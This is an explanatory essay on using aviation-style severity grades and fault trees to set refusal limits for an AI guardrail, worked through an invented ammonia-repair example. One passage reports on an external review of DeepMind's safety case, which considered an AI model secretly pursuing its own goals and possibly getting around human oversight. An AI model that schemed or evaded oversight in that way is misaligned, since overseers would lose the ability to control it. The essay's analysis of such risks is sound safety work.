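If H is a single yes-or-no event, a burn to one contractor's lungs counts the same as an ammonia cloud that kills a whole shift. A designer who wants the guardrail to be stricter about the cloud needs to define more than one harm event. Aircraft regulators have done this since the 1960s, sorting the effects of failures into grades and allowing each worse grade a lower probability.

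### Five grades and their limits

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a new airliner design is safe enough to carry passengers. The manufacturer has to identify every failure condition, meaning the effect that one or more failures would have on the aircraft and the people in it. The FAA's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets five grades of severity for these conditions.

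| Grade | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on passengers and others | Effect on the pilots | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | Inconvenience | None | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Discomfort | Slightly more work | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | Distress, possibly injuries | Discomfort or significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 |
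| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | Too much distress or work to perform reliably | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Usually destroyed | Two or more deaths | Death or incapacity | 1 in a billion |

A failure that hurts no passenger can still be graded hazardous if it would overload the pilots. The grades therefore cover events that come before an injury, as core damage does in a reactor accident.

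The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were working out how safe Concorde had to be. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that failures in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which allowed one in 10 million per hour for all such failures together. Adding up every failure to check the total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one in a billion per hour.

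The limit therefore depends on a guess about how many failure conditions could cause a crash. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions and each just met the limit, their combined probability would be ten times the budget. The FAA warns that the figures are not targets for the accident rate, and that a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience suggests the failure can happen. With rare exceptions, the design must not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

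The period over which risk is averaged also matters, because a long one can hide a short period of danger. Suppose the contractor's shut-off is disconnected for an eight-hour repair once a year, and a large ammonia leak has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting in any hour. Averaged over the year, the chance of a large leak with no shut-off is about 1 in 110 million per hour. During the repair it is 1 in 100,000, over a thousand times higher. The FAA's guidance rules out this kind of averaging. If a failure condition can arise only in certain phases of flight, such as landing, it has to meet the limit in those phases. A guardrail should likewise estimate the risk during the repair the contractor is asking about.

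### How "catastrophic" changed

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the previous edition of the guidance, had only three severity grades: minor, major and catastrophic. It defined a catastrophic failure condition as one that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing". The 2024 definition refers to multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aircraft, but a note adds that a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should normally count as catastrophic.

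The definition of a catastrophic failure now depends on how many people die, not on what the aircraft can still do. A failure that killed two passengers on an aircraft that then landed safely would not have been catastrophic under the literal 1988 definition, but it would be now. If it killed one passenger, it would be hazardous, and the allowed probability would be 100 times higher. Canada's regulator asked the FAA to count any death as catastrophic. The FAA refused in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that put the grades into regulation, because doing so would break with its own past decisions, industry practice and the European definition. These are reasons for consistency, and they do not address whether a failure that kills one person should be allowed to be 100 times more likely than one that kills two.

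The probability limit for the new grade between major and catastrophic is called "extremely remote". Two older FAA rules, on thrust reversers and propellers, use the same phrase for what the agency now calls "extremely improbable", which is 100 times less likely. The FAA did not change the old rules and restricted the new definition to the exact phrase "extremely remote failure condition". An AI developer who redefines a harm event can create the same confusion if older documents still use its name in the earlier sense.

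### A grade too low: the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. In both crashes, faulty sensor data caused software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The aircraft's new engines tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle, called a high angle of attack. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps in, and a high reading from one sensor could trigger it. If the pilots corrected the movement with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

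Boeing had to grade what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), written while both crash investigations were under way, describes how it did so. For normal flight, Boeing graded unintended activation as major, even when MCAS moved the stabilizer as far as it could. The grade rested on three conclusions about the pilots:

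- They would easily recognise the fault, from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the force on the control column.
- They could bring the aircraft level with the column or the trim switches.
- If the movement continued, they would treat it as a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for that, which includes switching off the electric trim.

Boeing used assumptions like these across all its models, consistent with FAA guidance that manufacturers should assume pilots would act immediately to remove the extra force on the column.

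Boeing also put pilots in a simulator to test the grade. The engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have done, but they didn't simulate the faulty sensor that triggered it. On the real flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to deal with all of these problems at once, with no obvious link between them.

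The Lion Air crew in Indonesia countered the nose-down movements more than 20 times in six minutes before losing control. The Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, electric trim was working again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

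The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight did cope with the same fault. The captain used the cutout switches and flew on to the destination with manual trim, so the assumption about pilots was not absurd. But he used the switches only after several activations, and when he turned the electric trim back on at one point, the problem returned. The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed.

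The grade depended heavily on pilots recovering from the fault. Suppose unintended activation just met the limit for a major failure condition, 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. If pilots always recovered, nobody would die, but if one crew in 100 failed, the aircraft would crash once in 10 million hours, 100 times the limit for a catastrophe. To stay within that limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail. Two of the three crews known to have faced the fault crashed. The sample is tiny, and other crews may have recovered without anyone noticing, but two crashes in three known cases are hard to reconcile with a failure rate of one in 10,000.

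A higher grade would have changed the engineering. Under the 1988 guidance, experienced judgement and a good record on similar aircraft were often enough for a major failure condition. Under the present guidance, a hazardous or catastrophic grade normally requires a detailed safety analysis, usually part calculation and part engineering judgement. The probability limit for a hazardous condition is 100 times stricter than for a major one. If Boeing had graded the event catastrophic, the design would almost certainly have failed, because even under the 1988 guidance a single failure could not generally be accepted as extremely improbable. In a fault tree with "MCAS pushes the nose down wrongly" as its top event, a false reading from one sensor would have sat directly beneath that event, with no AND gate.

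The certification process had problems beyond the grading. Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres and later extended it to low speeds. It reassessed the hazard in the simulator after the change in 2016 and kept the same grade. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that the certification process dealt well with separate changes but not with their combined effects or with human factors. Reuters reported that the panel also found that the documents sent to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it, and that Boeing staff who did certification work felt "undue pressures". If the FAA had understood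 the system better, it might have challenged the grade.

In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor first among the safety issues, ahead of the repeated commands. Boeing's new software compares both sensors. A separate board of experts asked for the final MCAS fault trees, and Boeing supplied them in a safety assessment dated August 2020, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

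The 2024 guidance is stricter about relying on the crew. A manufacturer has to verify that pilots would get a warning, recognise it and have a reasonable chance of acting in time, and has to consider what happens if they act late or not at all. But the FAA still doesn't consider it feasible to calculate how often crews make mistakes. If the checks succeed and the workload is reasonable, the analyst may assume that the crew takes the corrective action, in effect giving it a probability of 1.

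A guardrail designer can make the same mistake with the contractor by grading an ammonia leak during the repair as minor, on the assumption that he would smell it and leave. That might be true of a slow leak in a quiet room. But he might be on a ladder beside a running compressor, wearing a respirator that blocks the smell, after two false alarms. The designer should leave his chance of getting out of the definition of the grade, and the predictor should estimate that chance from these conditions.

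The FAA also grades the loss of protection itself. If an aircraft has only one system to detect and put out fires in the cargo hold, any single failure that disables the system has to meet the standard for a major failure condition, even though there may never be a fire. The loss of a warning also counts as major unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. By the same approach, the disconnected shut-off would be a graded event before any ammonia escaped. This would avoid the ban on a working practice that results from defining H simply as "the shut-off stays disconnected", because the limit on its probability would be much looser than for an injury.

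### Grades for the cold store

A designer who grades severity no longer has to pick one meaning of "serious" for the contractor's question. The limits and estimates in the table below are invented, and each event includes the events in the rows beneath it.

| Grade | Event during the repair | Refusal limit | Predictor's estimate if the answer is released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Ammonia irritates somebody's eyes or throat for an hour | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 |
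| Serious | Somebody gets a dangerous dose, or an injury that a hospital scores at 3 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Fatal | Ammonia kills somebody within 30 days | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The guardrail would refuse, because the estimate for a death is ten times its limit. A guardrail that used only the serious grade would have released the answer. Separate grades also make the refusal easier to explain, since the system can tell the contractor which grade caused it. An auditor can count the cases in each grade and will have many sore throats long before there are enough deaths to test the estimates.

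### What grades lose at their edges

Sorting risks into grades loses information, a problem the risk analyst Tony Cox set out in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix is a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high, and many organisations use the ratings to decide what to fix first.

Suppose that probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and that the grid splits each of them at 0.5. A risk is low if it falls in the lower half on both, high if it falls in the upper half on both, and medium otherwise. One of Cox's examples has risks whose probability and severity always add up to 0.75, so the worse outcomes are the less likely ones, as they usually are in practice. Two of them might be:

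| Probability | Severity | Rating | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

The risk with the lower rating has more than twice the expected loss. In this example, every risk rated low has a higher expected loss than every risk rated medium, so a manager who followed the ratings would do worse than one who chose at random.

Aviation avoids part of this because engineers calculate the probability and put only the severity into bands. The boundaries between bands still produce odd results. Suppose one failure condition kills a single passenger with a probability of 1 in 10 million per flight hour, and another kills two passengers with a probability of 1 in 100 million. The first is hazardous and just meets its limit. The second is catastrophic and has ten times the allowed probability, more than the factor of three the FAA may overlook.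 Yet the first would kill five times as many people on average. The catastrophic limit is also the same whether a failure kills two people or 300.

Severity grades are useful because engineers need to know early how much analysis to do, when nobody can estimate the probability to within a factor of five. Another defence of grades, following Kaplan and Garrick, is that expected deaths are the wrong measure, and a society may reasonably want to be stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. This defence is weaker because it justifies a rule that tightens as the number of deaths rises, but not a sudden jump between one death and two.

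The practical case for using only a few severity grades is weaker for a guardrail. Software can compare ten estimates with ten limits as easily as one, so a designer could add a grade for every few deaths and make the jumps between limits small. But each new grade needs its own defined event that an auditor can check.

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt PRA to AI by sorting both severity and probability into bands, with six levels of severity. They argue that new or very rare harms leave too little data for exact probabilities, so an assessor should aim for the right band, which may be as wide as a factor of ten. Cox's objection applies more strongly here than in aviation. If each band spans a factor of ten, two risks in the same cell can differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss. That is acceptable for finding risks that deserve more study, but too coarse for deciding whether one answer to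 the contractor is safer than another.

### Where AI developers and lawmakers draw the line

Most AI companies and lawmakers have set a single threshold for severe harm rather than a series of grades. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced models, sets a much lower threshold for "catastrophic risk". New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold for "critical harm", but the state has since amended the act to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

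A fourth example is Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and this one claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers, each working about a day a week for three months, found that the safety case never defined severe harm. Elsewhere, DeepMind had described it as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and had left it to society to decide which harms qualify. The reviewers argued that without an agreed definition, DeepMind had to state the scale of harm its argument covered. They needed a definition to carry out the review, so they wrote their own.

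| Definition | People | Money | Over what |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Not stated |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it | A single incident |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | At least 100 dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damages | Harm through one of the listed routes |
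| Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case | 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | More than $1 billion in losses | A single incident |

The thresholds differ widely. If an AI caused a crash like Lion Air's, which killed 189 people, the harm would exceed the thresholds set by the two states and the reviewers but fall well short of OpenAI's. None of these thresholds is close to the level of harm in the cold store case. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a single death can be a "serious incident".

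The definitions give exact figures but are less clear about what those figures count. California's law gives no test for a serious injury, and the choice of test can change the count a lot. In road statistics, Germany's total was more than three-quarters lower under the hospital score than under its national definition. At the same ratio, an incident with 60 serious injuries under the national definition would have 13 under the hospital score, and only the first total would be above the threshold. Financial thresholds have the same problem, because "economic damage" includes lost business, while "damage to property or loss of it" may not.

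The reviewers' own examples show how easy it is to apply a severity threshold inconsistently. To challenge DeepMind's claim that only a very stealthy AI could cause severe harm, they cited two accidents that needed no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The CrowdStrike loss exceeds the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. The Knight Capital loss was less than half that amount and nobody died, so it wasn't severe harm under the definition they had adopted, and only the CrowdStrike example supports their argument.

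The words "single incident" in California's threshold exclude harm that accumulates across separate incidents. Suppose an AI gives the same bad maintenance advice to 3,000 contractors, each at a different cold store, and each dies alone. The deaths would not meet the threshold, because no incident kills more than one person. OpenAI's wording would cover them, because it doesn't require a single incident. The case would probably fall outside California's law anyway, because the law counts only harm from expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, from serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from a model's escape from control.

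In each case, someone with an interest in the result makes the first judgement. OpenAI's leadership decides whether the company's safeguards are sufficient, on the advice of an internal safety group. In California, the developer assesses its own catastrophic risk, although the state's attorney general can sue it for breaking the law. The reviewers were independent, but they had only the published documents and little contact with DeepMind. Aircraft manufacturers also grade their own failure conditions, and the FAA then has to accept the grades. This check fails when the regulator doesn't understand the system, as happened with MCAS.

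The reviewers also borrowed a test from car safety, where engineers rate a hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it, and its controllability, meaning whether the driver could still avoid the accident. They rated controllability as uncertain for DeepMind's system because the model might get around human oversight. When Boeing graded MCAS, it had in effect assumed full controllability.

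None of the four definitions sets a maximum probability, which is the other half of the aviation method. The test in OpenAI's framework is whether safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough, and California's law refers to a "foreseeable and material risk". Neither gives a threshold at which a guardrail should refuse. Aviation's limit of one in a billion can't simply be copied, because it applies per flight hour and a chatbot's limit would apply per answer. If a system gave a billion answers a day, each with a one in a billion chance of contributing to a catastrophe, it would contribute to about one a day.

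That calculation is too pessimistic because the limit is a ceiling, and most answers about recipes or spelling would fall far below it. If one answer in a million came close to the limit and the rest carried no risk, there would be 1,000 risky answers a day and a catastrophe about once in 2,700 years. A designer therefore has to know how the estimates are distributed across answers before choosing the limit, much as the British regulators had to guess how many catastrophic failure conditions an aircraft had.

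## Calculating the probability with a fault tree for one AI answer

Safety engineers would produce the guardrail's estimate by drawing a fault tree for the harm event and combining the probabilities of its branches. For the contractor's question, the result depends heavily on which event is at the top of the tree.

### Writing the top event

Roberts and colleagues require analysts to state precisely, in every box of a fault tree, what the fault is and when it occurs. The timing matters because the same fault can be trivial or serious. When they rank the mishaps a man might have while driving to his office, broken windscreen wipers are less serious than a lost hubcap if the weather is clear, but more serious than a traffic jam if it is raining heavily. Likewise, a disconnected shut-off hardly matters once workers have drained the pipes, but it matters a great deal while the plant is running.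 Statements that cover both points get long, so they advise analysts to draw a bigger box and "resist the temptation to abbreviate ideas".

The top event must also be neither so general that the analysis becomes unmanageable nor so specific that the analyst sees too little of the system. Roberts and colleagues give examples of suitable events, such as a car that does not start when the driver turns the key, but no test for either mistake. Analysts of the Minuteman missile found that three trees, one of them for a motor that ignites by accident, were enough to take them through the whole system.

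The *Interim Reliability Evaluation Program Browns Ferry Team Fault Tree Guide* (Stewart, 1981) set stricter wording rules for engineers analysing the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. Every event had to be either true or false, and "maybe" statements were not allowed. A word like "insufficient" was usually acceptable, because the system fails below some flow of cooling water. Where the plant had spare pumps, though, "insufficient coolant flow" had to become something like "less than two-pump coolant flow". Stewart also wrote the circumstances into the top event, for example that a relief valve had already stuck open. The analyst then puts the circumstances in a separate box, takes them as given, and looks for the causes of the rest of the event.

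For the contractor, a top event in this style would be "at least 10 tonnes of ammonia escape before the shut-off is back in service, given that the plant is running". The EU's reporting threshold is 10 tonnes. For this calculation, the contractor works at a larger store, which holds 60 tonnes.

The analyst works down from the top event one step at a time. The immediate cause of the escape is that the pipework leaks and nothing stops the flow. An analyst who jumped straight to "the contractor left the shut-off disconnected" would miss the detector and the valve, which can fail by themselves. Under the No Miracles rule, the analyst also may not assume that a lucky breakdown interrupts the accident, such as a compressor stopping just as the pipe bursts.

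### From gates to a number

The tree below gives a probability for each failure during one repair. All of them are invented.

- Top event: at least 10 tonnes escape. AND gate, so all three of these must happen:
  - The pipework leaks (0.001).
  - The automatic shut-off fails. OR gate, so any one of these is enough:
    - The detector fails to sense the gas (0.01).
    - The valve sticks open (0.01).
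    - Somebody has disconnected the shut-off (0 or 1, depending on the case).
  - Nobody closes the line by hand in time (0.1).

Analysts can check a fault tree by confirming that every event beneath an OR gate is a more specific version of the event above it. A stuck valve passes this check because it is one way for the shut-off to fail. Disconnecting the shut-off is not a way for 10 tonnes to escape, because the pipework must also leak. An analyst who put it directly under the top event with an OR gate would have left out an AND gate. A crude filter that refuses every question about disconnecting a safety device makes the same mistake, because it treats the disconnection as enough to cause the harm.

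At an OR gate, the analyst adds the probabilities of the causes. With the shut-off connected, the detector and valve failures give 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The exact figure is 0.0199, because the sum double-counts the case in which both fail. Roberts and colleagues call this the rare-event approximation. It is accurate to within about 10 percent when each probability is below 0.1, and it overestimates. With the shut-off disconnected, the sum would be 1.02, which is impossible for a probability. The analyst should instead set the probability of failure to 1 and drop the other two causes, since a disconnected shut-off fails whether or not the detector and valve work.

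At an AND gate, the analyst multiplies, provided that the failures are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely. With the shut-off connected:

*0.001 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.000002, or 2 in a million*

In a real analysis, the inputs would come from failure records. Roberts and colleagues reprint figures from the Reactor Safety Study, which gave instruments a failure rate of about one per million hours, with a range from ten times lower to ten times higher. A detector's failure can go unnoticed until the next test, on average for half the time between tests, so the chance that it is dead at any given moment is roughly the failure rate times half that interval. With yearly tests, that is 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.004. At the top of the range it is 0.04.

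Analysts also reduce the tree to its minimal cut sets, the combinations of failures that are just enough to cause the top event. With the shut-off connected, the cold store has two, each with three failures: a leak, a missed hand closure, and either a dead detector or a stuck valve. With the shut-off disconnected, the only minimal cut set is a leak and a missed hand closure. Roberts and colleagues use the size of a cut set as a rough guide to its importance. If every part fails one time in 1,000, a single failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a pair 1 in a million and a set of three 1 in a billion.

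Cut sets also prevent a serious error in arithmetic. Suppose two pumps send water to a reactor through one valve, so that the water stops if the valve fails or if both pumps do. An analyst could draw this correctly as an AND gate with two branches, one for "the valve or either pump fails" and the other for "the valve fails, or both pumps do". If each part fails one time in 1,000, multiplying the branches' probabilities gives about 3 in a million. The true probability is about 1 in 1,000, more than 300 times higher, because a failed valve satisfies both branches at once.

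### Four events for one repair

The table compares four harm events that the designer could put at the top of the fault tree, each building on the one before. It assumes a 0.3 chance that somebody is in the cloud after a large release and receives a dangerous dose, the UK regulator's threshold for severe harm, and a 0.05 chance that a person with that dose dies. The guardrail compares the event's probability with a refusal limit of 1 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000).

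| Harm event | Calculation | Shut-off connected | Shut-off disconnected | What the guardrail does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Any leak | 0.001 | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻³ | Refuses in both cases |
| B. At least 10 tonnes escape | A × shut-off fails × nobody closes the line | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | Refuses only the disconnection |
| C. Somebody receives a dangerous dose | B × 0.3 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Refuses only the disconnection |
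| D. Somebody dies | C × 0.05 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Allows both |

Every row uses the same plant, failure rates and limit, yet the guardrail may refuse to discuss any repair, refuse only the disconnection, or allow everything. Event A is useless here because the shut-off does nothing to prevent a leak.

The disagreement between B, C and D is about how much risk to accept. A limit of 1 in 100,000 on a large release allows a death about once in 7 million repairs, because 1.5% of such releases (0.3 × 0.05) kill somebody. Applying the same limit to deaths would allow them 67 times as often. Adjusting the limit for each event removes the disagreement, because the factors that separate these three events don't depend on the shut-off. Adjusting the limit can't reconcile A with B, because the shut-off is one of the factors that separate them.

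### When one failure makes another more likely

Multiplying assumed that a disconnected shut-off has no effect on the person who might close the line by hand. Suppose, though, that one cable carries the detector's signal to both the valve and the alarm. Unplugging it silences the alarm too, and the operator finds out about the leak late or not at all. If manual isolation now fails 0.8 of the time instead of 0.1, the figures with the shut-off disconnected rise eightfold:

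- 10 tonnes escape: 0.001 × 1 × 0.8 = 8 × 10⁻⁴
- Somebody receives a dangerous dose: 2.4 × 10⁻⁴
- Somebody dies: 1.2 × 10⁻⁵

The guardrail that counts only deaths now refuses as well. Even a careful measurement of the 0.1, made in drills where the alarm sounded, could have led to the wrong result. Roberts and colleagues give the probability of two failures as the probability of one times the probability of the other *given that the first has happened*. If the second always follows the first, the second factor is 1 and the extra barrier doesn't lower the probability.

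The shared cable also affects the plant in its normal state. A dead detector leaves the alarm silent, while a stuck valve does not. So half of the shut-off's failures bring the 0.8 with them, and the chance of losing 10 tonnes with the shut-off connected is:

*0.001 × (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.1) = 9 × 10⁻⁶*

That is 4.5 times the original figure, and only just within the limit.

To find such links, Roberts and colleagues suggest labelling every component by features such as its manufacturer, its location and who maintains it. The analyst then looks for cut sets in which all the failures share a label. At the cold store, the shared label would be the contractor's name. He is working on the pipework that might leak, he has disconnected the shut-off, and he may be the nearest person to the hand valve, which he can't close if the gas overcomes him.

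If the analyst misses a dependence between events, the calculated probability will be too low, sometimes by a large factor. For systems that fail only through combinations of events, Roberts and colleagues consider the results useful for comparing designs but warn against relying on them as absolute values when dependence is strong. They write that precision in general "is not required (and is not believed!)", and look only for the right order of magnitude. A guardrail with a fixed limit depends on the absolute value, which is the use they trust least. In the example, the figure for deaths exceeds the limit by only a fifth, and would fall below it if the operator managed to close the line one time in three.

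Comparisons are less sensitive to errors in the inputs than absolute figures are. If the true leak rate is ten times higher than the analyst thought, all the figures for large releases rise tenfold, but the disconnection still multiplies the risk by the same amount. This favours the 2026 version of the rule by Bengio and colleagues, which is based on how much an answer adds to the risk. The effect of dependence doesn't fully cancel, because the shared cable raised the risk eightfold in one state and 4.5 times in the other.

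### What an auditor can check, and what a predictor offers

An auditor who doubts the result of a fault tree can find the number responsible and change it. If drills at the site show that operators fail to close the line three times in ten with the alarm working, the auditor replaces 0.1 with 0.3 and keeps the other numbers. The auditor can also see what the analyst left out. A neural network's direct estimate of the probability can be more accurate than a tree's, but it doesn't list the events and numbers an auditor would need to check it.

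Bengio and colleagues propose something in between, a predictor that can either answer directly, which is quick, or average over statements generated by another model, the Explainer. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true. Bengio and colleagues compare this to sketching a proof before deciding whether to believe a theorem. For the contractor's question, the Explainer might generate "the alarm and the shut-off share a cable" or "nobody else is on site". The system can return these statements with its estimate as an explanation.

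Such a list would handle dependence well, because the predictor can estimate how often an operator closes the line *when the alarm is silent*. It would also save the time and money needed to draw trees for a complex system, since the Explainer could propose statements about a question that no engineer has ever analysed. But the statements are samples of what seems relevant, and they may not cover every important route to the harm. They also come without gates, so an auditor who rejects one can't work out by hand what the estimate should have been.

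An auditor could recover some of the advantages of a tree by asking the predictor for the probability of each part. Suppose the predictor gives 0.001 for a leak with the shut-off disconnected, and 0.8 for nobody closing the line after such a leak. Its estimate for the large release should then be about 0.0008. If it answers 0.00005 when asked directly, at least one of the three numbers is wrong. Bengio and colleagues think the quick answers may be inconsistent in this way and hope the Explainer will reduce the problem. Passing this check wouldn't show that the numbers are right, since a predictor that badly underestimates leaks could still be consistent.

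### Failures that nobody drew

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study objected that analysts can't list every accident, and this objection applies to any fault tree. Roberts and colleagues concede that a tree covers only the faults the analyst judges most credible.

In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the material around some cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and disabled one reactor's emergency cooling systems, because cables for supposedly separate systems ran close together. Operators had to improvise a way to keep the core covered with water. The draft of the Reactor Safety Study, published the year before, contained little about fire.

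The world's reactor record supports the same conclusion. Up to and including the Fukushima accident in 2011, reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and at least five had melted much of their cores, or roughly one per 3,000 reactor-years. The American benchmark for core damage is one per 10,000 reactor-years. The comparison is crude because it mixes Soviet and Western designs, and because one tsunami caused three of the five meltdowns. Counting Fukushima once gives about one per 5,000. But the tsunami also illustrates the problem, because analysts had usually studied one reactor at a time and the wave disabled several together.

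The invented tree for the cold store has a hole of its own. It reaches a dangerous dose only through the loss of 10 tonnes, but in a small machinery room about half a kilogram can be enough. Suppose that one leak in 20 harms the contractor before any valve could close. That route alone has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and adding it changes event C a great deal:

| Probability that somebody receives a dangerous dose | Shut-off connected | Shut-off disconnected |
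|---|---|---|
| Tree as first drawn | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| With the small leak added | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |

The guardrail would now refuse in both cases. Comparing the two states doesn't help much either, because the disconnection appeared to multiply the risk by 50 but actually raises it by about 60 percent. Omitting a route that bypasses the barriers therefore distorts a comparison more than using a wrong leak rate.

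In defense of the method, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) claim in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, written for NASA, that it has repeatedly uncovered weaknesses that some of the best safety engineers had missed. They think it is especially good at finding combinations of common and nearly harmless failures. The Three Mile Island accident was such a combination. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. Before the accident, the Reactor Safety Study had named small leaks and human error among the main contributors to risk.

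Analysts can also reduce omissions by working in the opposite direction. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they list the ways each component can fail and follow the consequences forward. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend such methods for completeness. Starting from "a pipe joint weeps beside the contractor" would probably have exposed the missing route at the cold store. This method considers single failures, though, so analysts would still need the fault tree to find the shared cable.

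The strongest argument for fault trees is how widely people's risk estimates can differ without them. Early in the Apollo programme, NASA calculated an unacceptably low chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home. Stamatelatos and colleagues write that this put the agency off numerical risk analysis until 1986, when Challenger broke up on the 25th space shuttle flight. NASA had relied on qualitative methods in between, but its staff still made their own numerical estimates. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. A fault tree would have shown which failures the two groups disagreed about. Calculations can also be too pessimistic, as the Apollo one was, since six of the seven attempted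 landings succeeded and every crew that flew to the Moon came home.

An extremely cautious method, called a parts count, avoids omitting combinations of failures. It assumes that any single component failure brings down the whole system, and adds up the probabilities. For the cold store this gives 0.001 + 0.02 + 0.1, or about 0.12, which is 60,000 times the first estimate for a large release. A guardrail that used such figures would refuse nearly everything, and the sum would still leave out any component the analyst forgot.

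A predictor can learn from accident reports how often ammonia injures people during repairs, and that rate includes causes that no analyst listed in the tree. A designer could compare this rate with the tree's total and treat any large gap as a sign that branches are missing. The comparison depends on the quality of the reports, which tend to omit minor injuries, and it can't reveal a kind of accident that has never happened.

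### The AI as one box in the tree

Another difficulty, according to Wisakanto and colleagues, is that an AI can't be divided into components with known failure rates. They add that an AI can discover and exploit failure routes, so the list of ways it can fail changes while it is running.

This is a sound objection to drawing a fault tree of an AI's insides. It applies less to the cold store, because the analyst can choose where the system begins. In the definition Roberts and colleagues use, a system consists of discrete elements, and the analyst decides what to leave outside its boundary and where to stop dividing it. They advise stopping at failures for which data exist. The analyst can therefore leave the AI outside the system and treat its answer as an input, like the weather. The analyst then needs to know how often contractors act on the answer.

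Suppose that 95 percent of contractors leave the shut-off disconnected if the AI says that they may, and that 60 percent do so if the AI gives no answer. With the shared cable included, and the small leak beside the contractor left out, the probability of a death is:

- if the system releases the answer: 0.95 × (1.2 × 10⁻⁵) + 0.05 × (1.35 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵
- if it withholds the answer: 0.60 × (1.2 × 10⁻⁵) + 0.40 × (1.35 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 7.3 × 10⁻⁶

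Refusing would remove only about a third of the risk, since most contractors who got no answer would carry on anyway. The 2026 rule measures this difference as a rise in log-odds, here about 0.45. The rise would be almost the same for a large release or a dangerous dose, because the factors that separate those events from a death appear in the probabilities both with and without an answer, and so cancel. A designer who used that rule could choose among B, C and D without changing the limit, although event A would still show no rise.

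The percentages for what contractors do are the weakest numbers in the calculation and the ones that a new version of the AI could change. A more persuasive model might raise the 95 percent, and a reputation for refusing too often might raise the 60 percent. A developer could measure both by following up on a sample of questions at sites that agree to take part.

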